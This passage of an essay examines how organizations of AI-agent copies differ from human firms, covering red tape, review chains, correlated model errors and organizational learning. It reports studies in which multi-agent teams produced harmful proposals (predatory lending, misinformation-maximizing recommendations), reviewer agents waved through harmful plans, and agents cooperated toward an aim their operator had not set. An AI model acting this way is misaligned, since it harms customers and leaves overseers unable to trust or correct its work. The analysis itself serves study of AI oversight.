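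The next version of a model may also behave differently. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while for Google's models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. The models differ in size as well as generation, so the trend is uncertain. But a company that upgraded its machine workforce could change the aims of all its staff at once, which a company with human staff cannot do.

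### A consultancy staffed by copies

The most direct test of whether a group of copies behaves like one copy comes from Anthropic, which trains the Claude models. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single AI agents with organizations of agents on the same 12 tasks. The study used Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

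Ten of the tasks were for an AI consultancy. In each, a client wanted more profit or lower costs, and the easiest way to get it resembled conduct that a US federal agency had punished a real company for. AI agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single AI agent received a list of the roles and simulated a discussion between them. The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers who approved each other's code.

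A grading model scored the consultancy's proposals for business value and for adherence to Anthropic's constitution, the company's published statement of how Claude should behave. With Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher than single AI agents on business value but lower on ethics, by an average of 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters also scored 74 proposals without knowing which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and the organizations 0.38.

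In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. Its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minorities who kept extending their loans and paying late fees. A single copy refused to target them and suggested clearer loans and financial education instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organization proposed targeting customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans with regular refinancing, and preparing documents to defend this to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. The business score doesn't account for how regulators might respond to the proposal. Countrywide Financial, the lender whose case inspired the task, paid $335 million to settle charges of discrimination.

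In both software tasks, the measured score conflicted with something it left out. One task was to recommend 50 news articles that would get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more. Single copies of Opus 4.1 mostly combined a language model's predictions with fixed rules to keep out dubious articles. The organizations mostly used the predictions alone, which brought more views and more misinformation. The other task was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The organizations found most of the cheapest policies, which also missed the most cases. Holmström and Milgrom predicted this distortion for human employees, but here it occurred without bonuses.

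Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Dividing the work had narrowed what each copy thought about. Copies with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that only had to project revenue or search the web did their part without considering the whole proposal. A copy working alone had to think about all of it, so it always considered the ethics.

Objections also failed to spread. Copies busy with their own tasks ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the colleagues who sent them. Others added a caveat to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it, perhaps because they were trained to be helpful. In one run of the news task, a programmer devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced system but approved the plan without comment.

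How an organization handles refusals can determine whether a project goes ahead, even if every worker has the same scruples. Suppose each copy of a machine worker refuses a certain project 60% of the time. If eight copies decide independently and any one of them can stop the project, it goes ahead less than 0.1% of the time. If the organization bypasses those who refuse and needs only one willing copy, the project goes ahead 98% of the time. Real copies would not decide independently, and most projects need more than one worker, so the actual effect should be smaller.

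The results vary a lot between models. Upgrading from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 reduced the ethics gap from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. The organizations' business advantage also almost disappeared in both cases. On the news task, the gap stayed at 0.14. Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to Opus 4.1's, but the OpenAI models mostly had none. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores with or without colleagues, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. The grading also suits Claude models better, since OpenAI did not train its models on Anthropic's constitution.

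With the newer model, the problem nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, so it would be wrong to conclude that organizations of AI agents always behave worse than their members. But the Opus 4.1 experiments show that an organization can act differently from a single copy even when its workers share the same weights and a common goal, and none has a private interest.

### Looking good to the layer above

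The blogger Raemon argued that in human companies with many layers, only those at the very top and bottom are in touch with reality. Everyone in between, in this view, succeeds by looking good to a direct superior, who is trying to look good to someone else. *Recursive Middle Manager Hell: AI Edition*, a later post by another writer, applies the argument to chains of AI systems. In one of its examples, AI systems write applicants' cover letters and other AI systems screen them. Each side may become better at satisfying the other without the company getting better employees. The post offers this as a conjecture and has no data.

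For human managers, the argument relies partly on careers, which machine managers need not have. But selection can produce the same result without ambition. Suppose a manager picks the best-looking of ten drafts, and drafts vary independently in substance and polish, with a standard deviation of 10 points for each. A manager who could see the substance would pick a draft about 15 points better than average in substance. One who sees only the sum of the two would pick a draft about 11 points better than average in substance and 11 points better in polish. If the company uses the winning drafts as examples for the next round, it will teach its workers to produce polish as well as substance.

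In this example, the company still improves. The problem is more worrying if more polish means less substance, or if each layer sees less of the substance than the one below, because a manager who reads only summaries of summaries has little except polish to judge by.

Selection also works only if differences last. Copies that restart from the same weights every day can't become more flattering over the years, even if their managers always prefer flattery. For that to happen, the company would have to keep something from the copies that managers prefer, such as their instructions or notes, or train the model on their work. Patel suggests that AI firms do this by copying the teams that perform best. If a company judges performance by the information that reaches top managers, it might copy the teams that are best at reporting.

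Machine firms might be able to defend themselves because attention would cost them little. A human chief executive can rarely read what the lowest layer produces, but copies of a machine executive could check samples of it every day and compare them with the middle layers' reports. This would work only if the copies judged the product itself. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

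### What a shared aim would save

If copies did share an aim for the whole company, the savings could be large. Headquarters could ask a division head how much money a project should get and grant exactly that, instead of guessing from a vague report. Managers would have no reason to spend hours lobbying for a budget that someone else could use better. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) makes the general point that private information causes no such trouble when aims match and reports are truthful.

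Shen and colleagues have some evidence that agreement makes organizations more effective. They compared 90 versions of the consultancy, some of which included AI agents told to ignore ethics. When a version mixed these agents with ordinary ones, some other version always beat it on both business and ethics. The unbeaten versions had only one kind of agent, either all ordinary or all told to ignore ethics, so the benefit of agreement doesn't depend on whether the shared aim is good.

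A shared aim would not make information arrive sooner or make the two sales offices aware of each other's orders. The principal-agent problem would also remain, though in a different place. Aims can conflict at every layer of a human company, while in a company of copies the conflict could lie entirely between the workforce and its owner, as Patel concedes.

Machine workers that shared one aim could be harder to manage, because owners often learn about misconduct from people whose interests differ from the wrongdoer's. A bank officer's successor, for example, may expose an inflated rating, but a successor who shared the officer's aim would have no reason to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that many separate AI agents had cooperated toward an aim their operator had not set. An owner might therefore want some workers that don't share the common aim, such as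 auditors that run on another company's model, even if this brings back some of the disagreements that copying was supposed to end.

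## Checks, approvals and red tape

An owner who isn't sure that workers share the company's aims or do their jobs correctly can add checks. Every check takes time, and much of the frustration with large organizations concerns forms, signatures and committees. At GM, the committee that approved recalls added to the delay, but the rule that a changed part needs a new number could have saved years if the engineer had followed it. A machine workforce that abolished all of GM's procedures would have lost that rule too.

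### Useful rules and useless ones

The German sociologist Max Weber considered bureaucracy an efficient way to organize work and credited it with precision, speed and continuity. *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957) summarizes his account, in which officials with fixed duties apply general rules, so their superiors don't have to issue new instructions for every case. Colleagues can predict what each other will do, and a boss can't treat subordinates arbitrarily.

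Merton, an American sociologist, explained how the same arrangement can do harm. An organization needs reliable officials, so it teaches them to care about following rules and, to be safe, to care a little more than the work requires. Officials then treat the rules as ends in themselves, and apply them to cases that nobody had in mind when writing them. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for US citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau decided that he had left the country by going to Antarctica, although he had traveled on an American ship with an American expedition.

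Merton partly blames pensions and promotion by seniority, which reward caution, and partly blames officials' pride in established routines. Machine officials need not have these incentives or this pride. But developers also train AI models to follow instructions reliably, and they have the same reason to overdo it, because they can't foresee every case. A machine clerk might have rejected Balchen too, but it would at least have had time to look up the purpose of the residence rule and ask someone with the authority to make an exception.

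In 1993, the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman defined red tape as rules that remain in force and take effort to follow, but "have no efficacy for the rules' functional object". GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* (2022) quotes this definition, which is narrower than the everyday one, since people often call any annoying procedure red tape. Some red tape never had a legitimate purpose, and some outlived its purpose. An organization can therefore follow many written rules without being bureaucratic in the bad sense.

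The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what a rule is for. Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist, argued in 1977 that most red tape exists because somebody demanded it. Moynihan, in *What David Brooks Gets Wrong about the Time Tax*, quotes Kaufman's remark that "one man's red tape is another's treasured procedural safeguard." Brookings' *Red Tape* points out that the procedures that slow down a food company also protect its customers from tainted food. Moynihan describes a new university rule that required staff to register foreign trips with a contractor. Registering took Moynihan 20 minutes and led to a stream of useless emails. The traveler gained nothing, but a university president who once couldn't find out whether students were safe during a terrorist attack might think the rule worthwhile.

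Researchers therefore know little about how much procedure is red tape in Bozeman's sense. *Research Synthesis on Red Tape* (Sa, 2017) reports that many studies instead define red tape by managers' impressions that rules are burdensome and harmful. Such surveys measure how much rules annoy managers, who may not be the people the rules protect. They can't show how much a company would gain by repealing those rules.

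Machine workers could help with both halves of the definition. They could fill in the travel form in seconds, and they could search years of records for any time the form had been useful. Moynihan describes "sludge audits", which review whether procedures are worth their burden, and notes that these audits create procedures of their own. Machines would make the audits much cheaper. But people usually notice bad rules because following them is tiresome. If following rules took almost no effort, fewer workers would complain, and a machine workforce might accumulate useless rules faster than a human one.

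Some procedures also work only because they are tiresome. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *Bureaucracy As Active Ingredient* (2018), a doctor wants an insurer to pay for a $10,000 drug. The insurer hesitates to refuse outright because the doctor may be right and the patient could sue. If the doctor has to spend an hour on the phone to get approval, requests for patients who badly need the drug will still come in, but the doctor may suggest something cheaper to the others. An AI agent that made the calls for a few cents would defeat this filter. The insurer would then have to judge the requests on their merits or find another way to make weak ones costly. (Rules that prevent lobbying within a company have a similar hidden purpose.)

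### What a second signature is worth

Checks would be useful even if nobody lobbied or cheated, because any worker who evaluates proposals will sometimes reject a good one or accept a bad one. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval from everyone in a chain, with what they call a polyarchy, where any one reviewer can approve it.

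Suppose each reviewer passes 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and that reviewers make mistakes independently. If a project needs both of two reviewers to approve it, 81% of good projects pass (0.9 × 0.9) and only 4% of bad ones. If either approval is enough, 99% of good projects pass, but so do 36% of bad ones. The table adds a committee of three that votes by majority. It compares the rules for 50 good and 50 bad projects, where each good project that passes gains $1 million and each bad one loses $1 million.

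| Rule | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | $35.0 million |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 81% | 4% | $38.5 million |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 99% | 36% | $31.5 million |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 97% | 10% | $43.4 million |

The best rule for two reviewers depends on how much a bad project loses. If it loses only $200,000, letting either reviewer approve is best and gains the company $45.9 million. If it loses $10 million, requiring both to approve gains $20.5 million, while using a single reviewer loses $55 million. Ignition switches are closer to the $10 million case and shutdown menus to the $200,000 case, so Microsoft was probably wrong to give 43 people a say in the menu.

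Requiring too many approvals can do harm even when reviews are free and every reviewer is careful and competent. With the original stakes, a third required approval would stop nearly all the remaining bad projects, but it would also block so many good ones that the gain would fall from $38.5 million to about $36 million.

In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz weigh the benefit of more evaluation against its cost. In the example, a second required reviewer sees only the 55 projects that the first has passed, and adds $3.5 million. The second review is worthwhile if it costs less than about $64,000 per project, including the cost of delay. Machine reviewers would cost far less, so a company that used them should check more often. It could even have a committee of 101 machines decide by majority vote, which would almost never be wrong if the machines made mistakes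 independently.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Now suppose that the reviewers are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes. Two required approvals and the committee of 101 would each pass 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, the same as a single reviewer. The extra reviews take time and computing without improving decisions, and they may create false confidence.

Real copies fall between these extremes. If r is the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts on bad projects, the chance that both pass a given bad project is 0.04 + 0.16r. At a correlation of 0.4, about 10% of bad projects get through. At 0.9, about 18% do, which is close to the 20% that a single reviewer would pass.

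In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much error copies of the same model share. They asked 15 models 529 questions that people can answer only by rough estimation, and collected about 2.5 million answers. Each answer's error combines the model's typical error on that question, which every copy shares, with a random part that differs each time. Averaging many answers removes only the random part. The shared part made up about 91% of the variation, so averaging could remove little. A team of thirty copies typically had an error 1.7% lower than a single copy's. If the copies had been right on average on each question, the team's error would have been 74–79% lower.

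A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent answers. For N answers with a correlation of ρ,

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Thirty copies with a correlation of ρ = 0.906 are worth 1.1 independent answers. Thirty different models would be worth only 1.7 if their correlation were 0.591, the average Fortuna and Bertalanič found between models.

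Discussion made the copies agree but didn't make them much more accurate. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error almost unchanged. A manager who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become more confident for no good reason.

These were small models, with at most 72 billion parameters. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they still make seem to be more similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

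Some of this agreement would occur in any group, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but two studies suggest that models share more errors than people do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, and human panels between 4.0 and 5.8. However, the study treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so it didn't count mistakes that most of them shared, which makes human errors look more independent than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

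Kohli's results also show that a unanimous vote can be misleading. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9% of those. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02% of them. The whole panel scored 72%, while Kohli calculated that an independent panel would have scored about 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

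A majority vote can even do worse than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it. Shared errors are one cause, and another is that the vote gave weak models as much influence as strong ones.

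Recent models have the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Any system that only selects one of the models' answers must therefore fail on at least those 17. Seventeen is a small number, and a program graded the answers, so a few of the failures could be errors in the answer key.

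Chen's limit doesn't apply to a reviewer that finds a mistake and works out a new answer. Most of these experiments measure voting, and a reviewer who can see a colleague's reasoning may notice an error that it would have made itself. But the evidence on review is not encouraging. When Kohli's nine models chose the better of two responses, they were equivalent to 2.0 independent voters, and the best model scored 95.5% against the panel's 92.7%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges favor models that resemble them. Lattimer and colleagues report that AI agents tend to agree with what others tell them, even when it is wrong.

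Using a variety of models helps a little. Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy and reduced their error by 6.6%, although no mixture beat the most accurate model. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, so buying from several companies doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Giving the reviewer something the author didn't have, such as new facts or a physical test, is more promising. A second copy at GM that read the same warranty claims would probably also have treated the stalling as a nuisance. A copy that had taken apart an old and a new switch would have seen that they differed, as the outside expert did in 2013. Checking also works when mistakes are easy to recognize, which may be why a checking team helped in Lattimer and colleagues' experiments with mathematical proofs.

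### Should AI teams copy bureaucracy?

*Bureaucracy is all you need*, a blog post by 2084, argues that AI teams need bureaucracy because AI models, like people, are creative and unreliable. Human society gets reliable results from unreliable people by dividing responsibilities, holding status meetings and requiring formal requests for changes, so the post recommends giving AI agents fixed roles and rules for communicating. In its example, Dave finds medical articles and Pat summarizes them. Each is right 90% of the time, but they are unlikely to be wrong at the same time, so they should do better than 90% by checking each other.

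The example works only if Dave and Pat check the same work and make independent mistakes, and the post establishes neither. If each does a separate step instead, both steps will be right only 81% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two independent workers who are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time, and when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. The other 18% of the time they disagree, so they know to look again. Copies that always make the same mistakes never disagree, so they stay at 90% accuracy and get no warning.

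Wang, Jiang and colleagues think it is a mistake to organize AI agents like human staff (*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, 2026). They argue that software companies divide programs into modules and staff into departments largely because human working memory is small. An AI model can consider far more at once but, without special tools, remembers nothing between tasks. Dividing AI agents into roles such as product manager, developer and tester hides information they could have used and forces them to summarize for each other in ordinary language.

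In the main example given by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, a customer makes a vague request, and an AI product manager turns it into a detailed specification for a feature that nobody wanted. A human developer might remember past decisions and object, but the AI developer has no such memory and builds the feature perfectly. The AI tester then confirms that it meets the specification. They describe such a team as using a lot of computing "to flawlessly automate a bureaucratic failure."

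This case is invented, and the paper reports no experiment showing how often it happens. Memory might not prevent it, since people with long memories also build things nobody asked for. The tester's mistake is to check the product against the specification instead of the customer's request. A company could avoid this by giving the tester the original request and letting it consult the customer, which would take a machine workforce very little effort.

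Wang, Jiang and colleagues would replace most messages between AI agents with a shared record in the code itself, much as ants coordinate through scent trails. A temporary repair would carry a marker that fades once the problem has gone, so later agents would know they could remove it. Agents would face a penalty for changing code that many other parts depend on. This system could save many meetings, but the penalty is still a rule that protects the company from mistakes, and it could become red tape if the code changes and the formula that sets the penalty doesn't. The researchers also accept that roles such as manager and tester help people understand an AI team and hold someone accountable for it.

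Xian and colleagues take a position in between, arguing that AI teams should borrow principles from human organizations but adapt them to machines. A team of medical AI agents, for instance, could divide its work by specialty, as hospitals do, or by step, with one agent for each stage of a diagnosis. Dividing the work by step makes errors easier to trace and rules easier to enforce. They judge an arrangement by whether it outperforms a simpler one on the same tasks. The phased organization with a checking team met that standard in mathematics, but Kohli's panel of nine judges did not.

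### Approvals from outside

A company can repeal its own rules, but not those imposed by courts, regulators, customers and voters. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that such constraints explain much of how government agencies behave. An agency generally can't keep the money it saves, can't hire, buy or build as its managers see fit, and has to pursue goals that legislators chose. Its managers therefore have more reason to avoid breaking a rule than to finish early.

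Size alone doesn't produce red tape. In *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, Wilson points out that the US Social Security Administration employed only 73,000 people in 1971, although the government paid out $54 billion in social insurance that year. He also argues that if a government hired one teacher for every two pupils, its enormous staff need not be bureaucratic. Moynihan attributes bureaucracy in public bodies to public scrutiny. Their mistakes make the news, and politicians respond by adding offices and reports without removing the old ones. An agency staffed by machines would also make mistakes, and these would probably get even more news coverage.

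Private companies also need outside approval, which limits how much they can gain from faster staff. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of which the company spends waiting for outsiders. If machine workers do the other 60 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days. If they do it a hundred times as fast, it takes 40.6. It can never take less than 40 days, so the company can finish at most 2.5 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with the wait as the part that can't be sped up.

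The company may be able to shorten the wait. If 15 of the 40 days pass because a regulator returns an incomplete application, machine workers who file it correctly the first time would cut the wait to 25 days and raise the limit on the speedup from 2.5 times to four. The company could also run many projects at once, so total output could grow by much more than 2.5 times even if each project still waited. But if every company did this, the regulator might not keep up. A regulator that receives 12 applications a month but can handle only 10 will have a backlog of 24 after a year, and new applicants will wait more than two months before anyone looks at their files.

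Regulators could hire their own machine workers. That would shorten the queue, though a regulator that used the same model as an applicant would tend to overlook that applicant's mistakes. Courts and voters might also refuse to let machines approve other machines' work, at least until they had seen how well it worked.

Machine workers could also bring new approvals. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit, on condition that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterward, and then they check a weekly sample. A doctor who prescribes an acne cream doesn't normally need a second doctor's approval, so at first the machine would have to go through more procedure than the doctor it replaces.

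Such stages would make statistical sense. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 cases, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%. After 500 clean cases, they can be equally confident that it is below 0.6%. These estimates hold only if the physicians would notice an error and later patients resemble earlier ones. Even then, an error rate of 0.5% would still be possible, which would mean 500 serious errors in 100,000 prescriptions.

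Copying makes this kind of approval far more valuable to a machine workforce. Each human doctor has to earn a license separately, but 500 reviewed cases could support any number of copies of the same system, so the reviews would cost almost nothing per prescription. However, the reviews are much weaker evidence about the next version of the model, which may make different mistakes. If a regulator required each new version to start again with 100 supervised patients, a company that updated its model every month might never get past the early stages.

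## Resistance to change and the difficulty of copying success

A company that needs fresh approval for each new AI model has a good reason to keep the old one. But large organizations also keep outdated methods when no regulator is involved, and they lose good methods they want to keep. People tend to confuse three problems. Inertia means failing to change when change would be worthwhile. Forgetting means losing knowledge. Failed replication means being unable to reproduce a good unit elsewhere. An army that drills every recruit in an outdated way of loading guns has only an inertia problem, because it remembers the drill and can teach it anywhere. The Indian textile plants, which adopted new practices and later dropped about half of them, had a forgetting problem.

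### Why organizations keep their routines

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter describe a firm's routines as its memory. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as setting up a machine or approving a loan. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully explain it. An experienced operator may hear that a cutting tool is going dull without being able to describe the sound. The firm keeps such knowledge mainly by using it. Nelson and Winter also compare routines to a truce. Once departments have settled who does what, a manager who reopens one detail may restart the whole argument, so leaving a mediocre routine alone can be sensible.

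The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that inertia is a by-product of reliability. Customers, investors and courts favor organizations that perform consistently and can account for what they did. This requires a structure that stays much the same from day to day, and such a structure is hard to change. Reorganizing is also dangerous, because the old routines stop before the new ones work properly. If Hannan and Freeman are right, competition favors organizations that resist change. Some inertia would then not count as inefficient under Williamson's test, unless somebody could show a way to be as reliable with less of it.

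Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found in 1990 that inertia can hold back even a firm that is trying to change. They studied makers of aligners, machines that position the patterns for computer chips on silicon wafers. Kasper Instruments was a leading maker of aligners that pressed the pattern against the wafer. Later machines left a tiny gap between the two, so accuracy depended on new relationships between familiar parts. When Kasper's engineers examined Canon's successful machine of this kind, they judged it a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981. Henderson and Clark argued that a firm's knowledge of how parts fit together is built into its departments, who talks to whom, and what people have learned to ignore, so nobody thinks to question it.

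Machine workers would weaken some of these mechanisms. An AI model's skill is also largely tacit, but the company copies it whenever it copies the weights. A truce between departments matters less if they have no rival aims. A company that keeps a saved copy of its old workforce can also try out a new one at much lower risk. Kasper's problem looks harder to avoid. Copies that each work on one part of an aligner would mostly get questions about that part, and they might well have misjudged Canon's machine as Kasper did.

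### Forgetting and failed transfers

The best-known measurements of forgetting come from the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied them in 1990. The usual model of learning assumed that a yard benefits equally from every ship it has ever built. They instead let a yard's stock of knowledge K fade from month to month:

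K(this month) = λ × K(last month) + output this month.

A λ of about 0.75, meaning that a yard kept about 75% of its knowledge from one month to the next, fitted the production records well. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have kept only 3% of its knowledge after a year. Peter Thompson reanalyzed the program with fuller records in 2007 and estimated a loss of about 4–6% a month, which would leave about half after a year. The estimated loss therefore depends a lot on the data and the model, though even the lower estimate is considerable.

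In a 1996 study, Gabriel Szulanski examined 122 attempts, across eight companies, to transfer a good practice from one part of a company to another. He found three obstacles that mattered more than motivation. The receiving unit lacked the background to use the practice, the two units had a difficult relationship, or nobody knew exactly why the practice worked. Managers often blame failed transfers instead on jealousy or on people's dislike of ideas from elsewhere. The findings come from questionnaires, and people may be reluctant to admit to jealousy. Still, the results suggest that a company can't make its best practices spread just by paying people to adopt them.

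### Why the best companies don't take over

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that the best company of 50 years ago hasn't filled every industry with its descendants because companies can't replicate. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies vary a great deal in efficiency, and bankruptcy selects among them, but they consist of people and have no "corporate DNA" to copy. A division that a large corporation spins off may have none of what made the parent good, and a company that it buys keeps its old character.

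Branwen applies the same reasoning to a single company over time. To stay good, a company has to reproduce its culture as staff come and go, and it usually fails. It grows sluggish until a shock or a newcomer drives it out of business. This failure also keeps good companies from spreading without limit. Bankruptcy gives very little guidance, because it is one bit of feedback on what may be billions of decisions. Good decisions should become more common among surviving companies, but the gains build up only if companies pass those decisions on reliably.

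*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes a related argument from an equation by George Price. In a simplified form,

average improvement per generation = hS − d.

S is how far the parents are above average, h is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit, and d is what each generation loses through copying errors and decay. Suppose the parents are 20 points better than average and d is 2 points. If offspring inherit 90% of the advantage, the average rises by 16 points per generation. If they inherit 10%, the average doesn't rise, even though the parents are just as good.

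Chains and franchises, however, show that good formats can spread and drive out worse ones. McDonald's has copied its restaurant more than 40,000 times. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in 2006 that nearly all the growth in American retail labor productivity during the 1990s came from more productive stores replacing less productive ones. New stores of large national chains contributed disproportionately.

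However, these chains copy only their outlets. McDonald's can give a new restaurant its menu, kitchen layout, suppliers and manual, but it has not produced a second head office that could invent the next McDonald's. Even the outlets aren't copied completely. Eric Darr, Argote and Epple followed 36 pizza stores of one brand in Pennsylvania, owned by ten franchisees, for a year and a half. The brand had given all the stores its original methods. As a store gained experience, its costs fell, and other stores with the same owner benefited too, but stores with different owners did not.

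Branwen's argument therefore works better for whole corporations than for their parts. Competition law, customers' varied tastes and the rising cost of a head office would also limit the spread of good companies, even if they could copy themselves perfectly. Branwen adds that, apart from gains from new technology, the average corporation is little more efficient than it was 50 years ago, but offers no measurements. Gains from technology are also hard to separate from gains from better management when a chain spreads both bar codes and a better way to run a store.

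### What a machine workforce could copy

Branwen contrasts corporations with software such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose copies all play as well as the original. Patel suggests that a machine company could copy a good team and run it on a thousand projects at once. It could store the team's weights, instructions and records, so it would lose nothing when a worker left. It also wouldn't have to know why the team was good, which would remove one of Szulanski's obstacles. But copying a team doesn't copy its customers, its location or its suppliers' trust, and some of its success may have depended on them.

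Some of the success may also have been luck. Suppose a company runs 100 teams whose results have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck accounts for half of the variance. The best team will typically score about 25 points above average, but perfect copies of it will average only about 12.5 points above. In Price's terms, h is only 0.5 even though the copying is flawless. The company could reduce this error by running the same team on the same work many times. Lattimer and colleagues point out that, unlike people, AI agents can be "rolled back, replayed, and forked", so a company could also test a new structure on last year's cases and return to the old one if the new one did worse. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) describes a partial version of this, in which a supervising AI agent studies how each team succeeded or failed and designs the next one.

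Restoring a company's old staff after a reorganization doesn't undo the effects outside the company. If the reorganized company upset its customers for a month, for example, they may not come back.

Outsiders can also hold a company to its old methods, even if its staff adapt quickly. Machine workers could all switch to a new order format at once, but if 2,000 customers have software that reads the old format, the company will have to support it until they change too. Programmers know a version of this problem as Hyrum's law: once an interface has enough users, every detail of its behavior, including the mistakes, will have somebody who depends on it.

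### Learning the wrong lesson

In 1988, Barbara Levitt and James March described superstitious learning, in which people feel sure they have learned from experience but are wrong about what caused the result. For example, a manager who reorganizes just before a boom may credit the reorganization. Lattimer and colleagues report superstitious learning in AI agents too.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how a lesson drawn from a chance failure affects later choices. Each of 256 invented office tasks offered two tools, and a log of several hundred runs showed that one was clearly more reliable. An AI model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh copy of the model then received the lesson and the full log, and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, copies chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared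 with 0.4% when they received an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. Copies in both conditions had information about the failure, so the lesson caused the difference.

Some of these choices were defensible, because a recent failure may be a sign that a tool has broken. When the log included a statement that failures were independent, the effect was about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 when it didn't. The effect reached 35 points in one model but was below 10 in all five recent Claude and GPT models. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. When the instructions allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change, the rate of bad choices fell to 3.1%. Human organizations could use the same option, since their managers often feel obliged to add a rule after every accident.

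A false lesson can be hard to correct. In one case in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), the records in an AI agent's memory happened to link doubling a number with Tuesdays. The agent worked out that the right answer to a new problem was 61, but still doubled it and answered 122. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) explains that such errors can reinforce themselves because the false lesson stays available for every later task, and the actions it leads to produce the next records. For example, if a company wrongly concludes that a supplier is unreliable, it stops ordering and never gets the deliveries that would prove the conclusion wrong.

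Training can build similar mistakes into the weights. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that AI agents rewarded for success learned to pick tools based on superficial cues in the request. The habit largely disappeared when the cue matched the right tool less than about 80% of the time, and an extra reward for using tools only when necessary eliminated it. A company that trained its AI workforce on its past successes would have to look for such cues, because every copy would inherit the habit of relying on them.

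The more widely a lesson is shared, the more it matters whether the lesson is right. Suppose a new method works 80% of the time and the old one 70%. If ten departments each try the new method once and drop it after a failure, the chance that all ten drop it is about one in ten million. If all ten instead follow the first department's result, the chance is 20%. But machine workers could share their results as well as their lessons. If 1,000 copies of a worker tried each method once and pooled the outcomes, they would almost certainly identify the better one. A company of machine workers should therefore keep the evidence for each lesson, so that later copies can reconsider the lesson.

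### Carrying experience to the next job

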